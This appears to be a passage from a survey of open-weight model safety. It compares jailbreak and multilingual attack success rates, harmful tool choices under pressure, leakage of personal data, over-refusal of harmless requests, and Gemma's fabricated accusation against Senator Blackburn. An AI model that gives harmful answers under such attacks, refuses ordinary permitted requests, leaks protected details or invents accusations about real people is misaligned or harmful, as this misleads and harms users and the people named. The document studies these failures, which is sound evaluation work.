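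The definition of a successful attack can also change the measured success rate by a factor of two or more. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) first counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, which gave a rate of 68.7 percent for Gemma 3. The rate fell to 33.7 percent when he counted only answers that a judge model also labelled harmful. The four Gemma generations ranked in the same order under both definitions.

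### Resistance to adversarial prompts

Pal also gave the models the same 400 requests in an adversarial form meant to get past their refusals. The table shows the percentage of requests that received a harmful answer.

| Model | Plain request | Adversarial form |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 11.8 | 70.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.0 | 65.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.8 | 65.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.6 | 53.8 |
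| Phi-3.5-mini, 3.8B | 4.8 | 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.8 | 51.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, 47B | 6.0 | 41.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.4 | 17.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.8 | 12.6 |

Harmful answers rose by far more percentage points in the small models than in the large ones under the adversarial test, but much of this difference comes from the small models' higher starting rates. For a model that gives harmful answers at a rate p, the odds of a harmful answer are p ÷ (1 − p). The adversarial test multiplied these odds by between 5.7 and 18.1, and the factor was similar for small and large models. A tenfold increase in the odds raises a rate of 2 percent to 17 percent, and a rate of 10 percent to 53 percent. The plain test ranked the models in almost the same order as the adversarial one, so it is a fair guide to which model is safer, but it greatly understates how often each one fails under attack.

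Pal ran the small models himself with 4-bit quantization and accessed the large ones through hosted services, so size isn't the only difference. Quantization alone is unlikely to explain gaps of 40 points or more.

Phi-3.5-mini did much better than other models of its size. Pal doubts this lead because some replies that the judge counted as harmful may have been too confused to be useful. When he subtracted all confused replies, Phi's rate of harmful replies fell to 16.2 percent. The same subtraction leaves Llama 3.2 3B at 36.4 percent, so the lead seems to hold.

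In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation*, four of the five models gave harmful answers to less than 4 percent of the inputs. Some of that apparent safety came from misunderstanding the inputs, which Llama 3.2 3B did 28 percent of the time and Gemma 2 9B only 3 percent. The fifth model, Mistral 7B, misunderstood about 40 percent of the inputs and gave harmful answers to 84 percent of the rest.

Mitra compared one model from each Gemma generation, using a program that adapted its prompts to each model. Gemma 1 gave harmful answers to 21.3 percent of the prompts the program collected, Gemma 2 to 19.0 percent, Gemma 3 to 33.7 percent and Gemma 4 to 12.3 percent. The pattern was similar for plain requests, where Gemma 3 gave harmful answers to 11.3 percent and Gemma 4 to 4.6 percent. Mitra ran the search only three times per model, and a larger judge model confirmed 34 of the 46 harmful verdicts it checked.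 The models also grew from 7 to 31 billion parameters over the four generations, so the comparison can't separate the effect of generation from that of size.

These results support Google DeepMind's claim that Gemma 4 is safer than Gemma 3, but Deniz and colleagues found that Gemma 4 31B answered 20.0 percent of their prompts unsafely, compared with 14.5 percent for Gemma 3 27B. Gemma 4 may well be better at refusing the kinds of request that Google DeepMind tested, but not every kind. In Mitra's test it still gave harmful answers to about half of the prompts asking for misinformation, which is not on Google DeepMind's list of safety policies for Gemma 4. Both studies' figures are for the 31-billion-parameter model, so they are only indirect evidence about the versions that fit on a phone.

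Someone who wants harmful answers may not need adversarial prompts, because they can use a model whose safeguards have been removed. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs (2026) found 3,471 original models of this kind on the sharing site Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026.

### Languages other than English

Developers write most of their safety examples in English, and refusals learned from them don't always carry over to other languages. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) repeats an older test with three models from 2024. Llama 3.1 8B gave safe answers to 83 percent of harmful requests in English, 32 percent in Arabic and 15 percent in Korean. Gemma 7B fell from 93 percent in English to 57 percent in Arabic and 51 percent in Korean. Qwen2.5 7B stayed above 81 percent in all three languages, so a model of this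 size can do much better than the other two did.

Newer models also vary. Neuwinger and colleagues started from 200 harmful English requests, translated and reworded them in 60 languages, and made harmless versions by replacing only the dangerous words. These were some of the results:

| Model | Harmful answers, English | Harmful answers, translated | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
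| gpt-oss-20b | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 0.0% | 1.9% | 25.1% |
| Apertus 8B | 8.5% | 10.1% | 10.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |

Testing Olmo only in English would suggest that it never answers such requests. Gemma's rate fell slightly after translation, but on a second set of 500 requests in 44 languages it rose from 0.8 to 3.2 percent. English results therefore don't predict whether a model will do better or worse in other languages.

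Of the small models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has the best safety score and also refuses harmless requests most often. The score may slightly overstate its safety because the judge model is from the same family, though two judges from another family confirmed the main findings on a sample of 5,000 answers. The measured rates of refusing harmless requests are probably overestimates for every model. Human experts who checked the prompts agreed with only 65 percent of the "harmless" labels. When they disagreed, it was often because the altered request still seemed harmful to them.

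A safety team that only translates its English tests would also miss failures that depend on local knowledge. When the researchers replaced general terms with local groups, events or institutions and kept the rest of the wording fixed, the models gave harmful answers about as often as before, but fewer than half of the requests that produced them were the same.

Neuwinger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on refusals and harmless answers in many languages to test whether more data would help. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 21.5 to 4.3 percent, and languages missing from the training data improved almost as much as those in it. This is good evidence that too little training data caused much of the gap, because the model's size didn't change. But the rate of refusing harmless requests rose from 2.7 to 28.4 percent, and further training with DPO lowered it only to 19.8 percent. Accuracy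 on school mathematics fell from 83.0 to 76.2 percent over the two stages.

Safety training may work less well in languages with little text on the web. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) measures the internal signal that precedes a refusal in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. In most combinations of model and language, harmful prompts produced less than 10 percent of the signal they produced in English. A weak signal suggests a weak refusal, but it doesn't measure how often the models would give a harmful answer.

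### Longer conversations, tools and documents

Most of these tests consist of single questions, as do most safety training examples. In a longer conversation, the model also has to keep track of where the requests are leading. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) reports much higher rates of harmful answers in adversarial conversations with hosted models, which are generally larger than those people run at home. For most of these models, the rate in Afrikaans was close to the English rate, in a range of 60.0 to 78.2 percent. The rates in isiXhosa and isiZulu were lower, but the models also wrote more irrelevant text and gibberish in those languages, so the lower rates don't show that the models were safer.

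Models can also do harm by using tools, such as a program that sends e-mails or changes files. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests whether models choose harmful actions as the pressure on them rises. Qwen3 8B made 75.7 percent of its harmful choices before the testers applied any pressure. The figure was 55.4 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and 20.5 percent for the 70-billion-parameter version. Each model's percentages add up to about 100 across all the pressure levels, so they don't measure how often it failed. They suggest that the two small models needed little pressure when they failed.

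Many applications give a model documents that contain personal data. Deniz and colleagues placed invented personal details in legal and medical documents and set each model six kinds of task that could reveal them. Gemma 4 31B withheld the details 45.3 percent of the time, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) 43.8 percent, Gemma 3 1B 29.8 percent and Gemma 3 27B 25.4 percent. The best hosted model withheld them 53.9 percent of the time. The models revealed the most when the task looked like ordinary office work. When asked to paraphrase a patient's record, they repeated the protected details 93.9 percent of the time on average.

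That isn't always a failure, because a doctor who asks for a reworded record may well want the patient's name in it. It is a failure when the person reading the answer has no right to see the document. These results suggest that if a search tool gives a model the choir page, for example, the model's safety tuning would do little to protect Joan Petty's number. The tests did not measure whether a model has memorized personal data in training, because the testers supplied the details in the prompt.

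### Gemma and Senator Blackburn

At a Senate hearing on 29 October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, complained that Gemma had invented criminal accusations against the conservative activist Robby Starbuck. Markham Erickson, a Google vice president, replied that hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up) are a known issue and that Google was working to reduce them.

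The next day, Blackburn (2025) wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about Gemma's answer to a question about whether she had ever been accused of rape. According to her letter, Gemma replied that a state trooper had accused her of non-consensual acts during a 1987 election campaign, and added links to supposed news articles. Blackburn wrote that nobody had ever made such an accusation, that the trooper did not exist and that the campaign took place in 1998. The links led to error pages and unrelated articles.

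Whitwam (2025), in *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator's complaint*, reported that Google withdrew Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, within hours of the senator's letter being published. Google said that AI Studio is for developers and that other people had been using Gemma there to ask factual questions. According to VentureBeat, the company said it "never intended this to be a consumer tool or model". Developers could still use Gemma through the API.

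The withdrawal had no effect on copies that people had already downloaded, as Senator Marsha Blackburn pointed out in a second letter, parts of which her office published in *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025). According to the letter, Google had replied in writing that such answers were unavoidable in all large language models, and had distinguished developer models from consumer products. Google evidently didn't dispute that Gemma had produced the story.

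Google's reply is reasonable for AI Studio, where users had to confirm that they were developers. But developers use Gemma to build products for the public, and a person who asks such a product about a neighbour or a politician may not know that it runs on Gemma. In practice, Google's reply leaves those developers to prevent false answers.

Blackburn argues that Google could have prevented the answer, since its consumer product, Gemini, did not repeat the accusation when asked the same question. Gemini's response is weak evidence about what training alone can do, because Google can add checks around Gemini that a downloaded copy of Gemma lacks.

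### Why filters and refusals don't stop false accusations

A personal-data filter can't stop a model from making up an accusation, because the model can put one together from thousands of reports about other people. Suppose a filter has removed every page about Joan Petty, and a user asks whether she was ever accused of stealing from the choir. The training data still includes local newspaper reports about missing club funds, so the model can produce a believable story with a date and a sum of money. Filtering could make this more likely by removing facts that contradict the story. Similarly, Ramesh and colleagues found that models trained with differential privacy made up details they had not learned.

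Refusal training doesn't fit the problem either, because asking whether a politician has been accused of a crime is legitimate. A model that refused all such questions would also withhold true answers that voters need. The harm comes from false answers, which people comparing answers during training may not notice if both sound plausible. Joan might never learn what a model had written about her, while a senator can at least correct the record publicly.

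Training a model to admit that it doesn't know is a more direct remedy, but model size matters a great deal here. Deniz and colleagues asked models factual questions based on Wikipedia and counted "I don't know" as acceptable. Gemma 3 1B still gave false answers to 53.6 percent of the questions, compared with 14.4 percent for Gemma 3 27B and 10.9 percent for Gemma 4 31B. Gemma 3 1B was also the safest of the three on the harmful prompts, so a small model's good refusal score doesn't show that its statements about people are reliable.

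The Blackburn case shows that Gemma could produce a false accusation, but not how often it would. She didn't specify in her letter which version produced the answer or how many times anyone asked. If a model produced such a story once in 200 attempts, someone who asked ten times would have a 95 percent chance of not seeing it. The OECD's *Google Suspends Gemma AI After Defamation Incident Involving U.S. Senator* (2025) records the case in a public incident monitor, but counting the monitor's entries doesn't give a rate either, because the press doesn't report most false answers and nobody knows how many questions people put to downloaded models.

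Blackburn also asked Google whether the training data, the fine-tuning or the way the model was running had caused the false answer. Calling the answer a hallucination doesn't identify the cause. Because the weights are public, an outsider could ask the base model and the tuned model the same question a thousand times each and compare the results. If both produced false accusations equally often, tuning would probably not be the source, though it would have failed to correct the problem. But without the training text, the outsider still couldn't rule out that the story came from a web page. Mitra faces the same difficulty in explaining Gemma 3's higher rate of harmful answers, which could come from its new ability to process images, a different mix of training data or a change in tuning.
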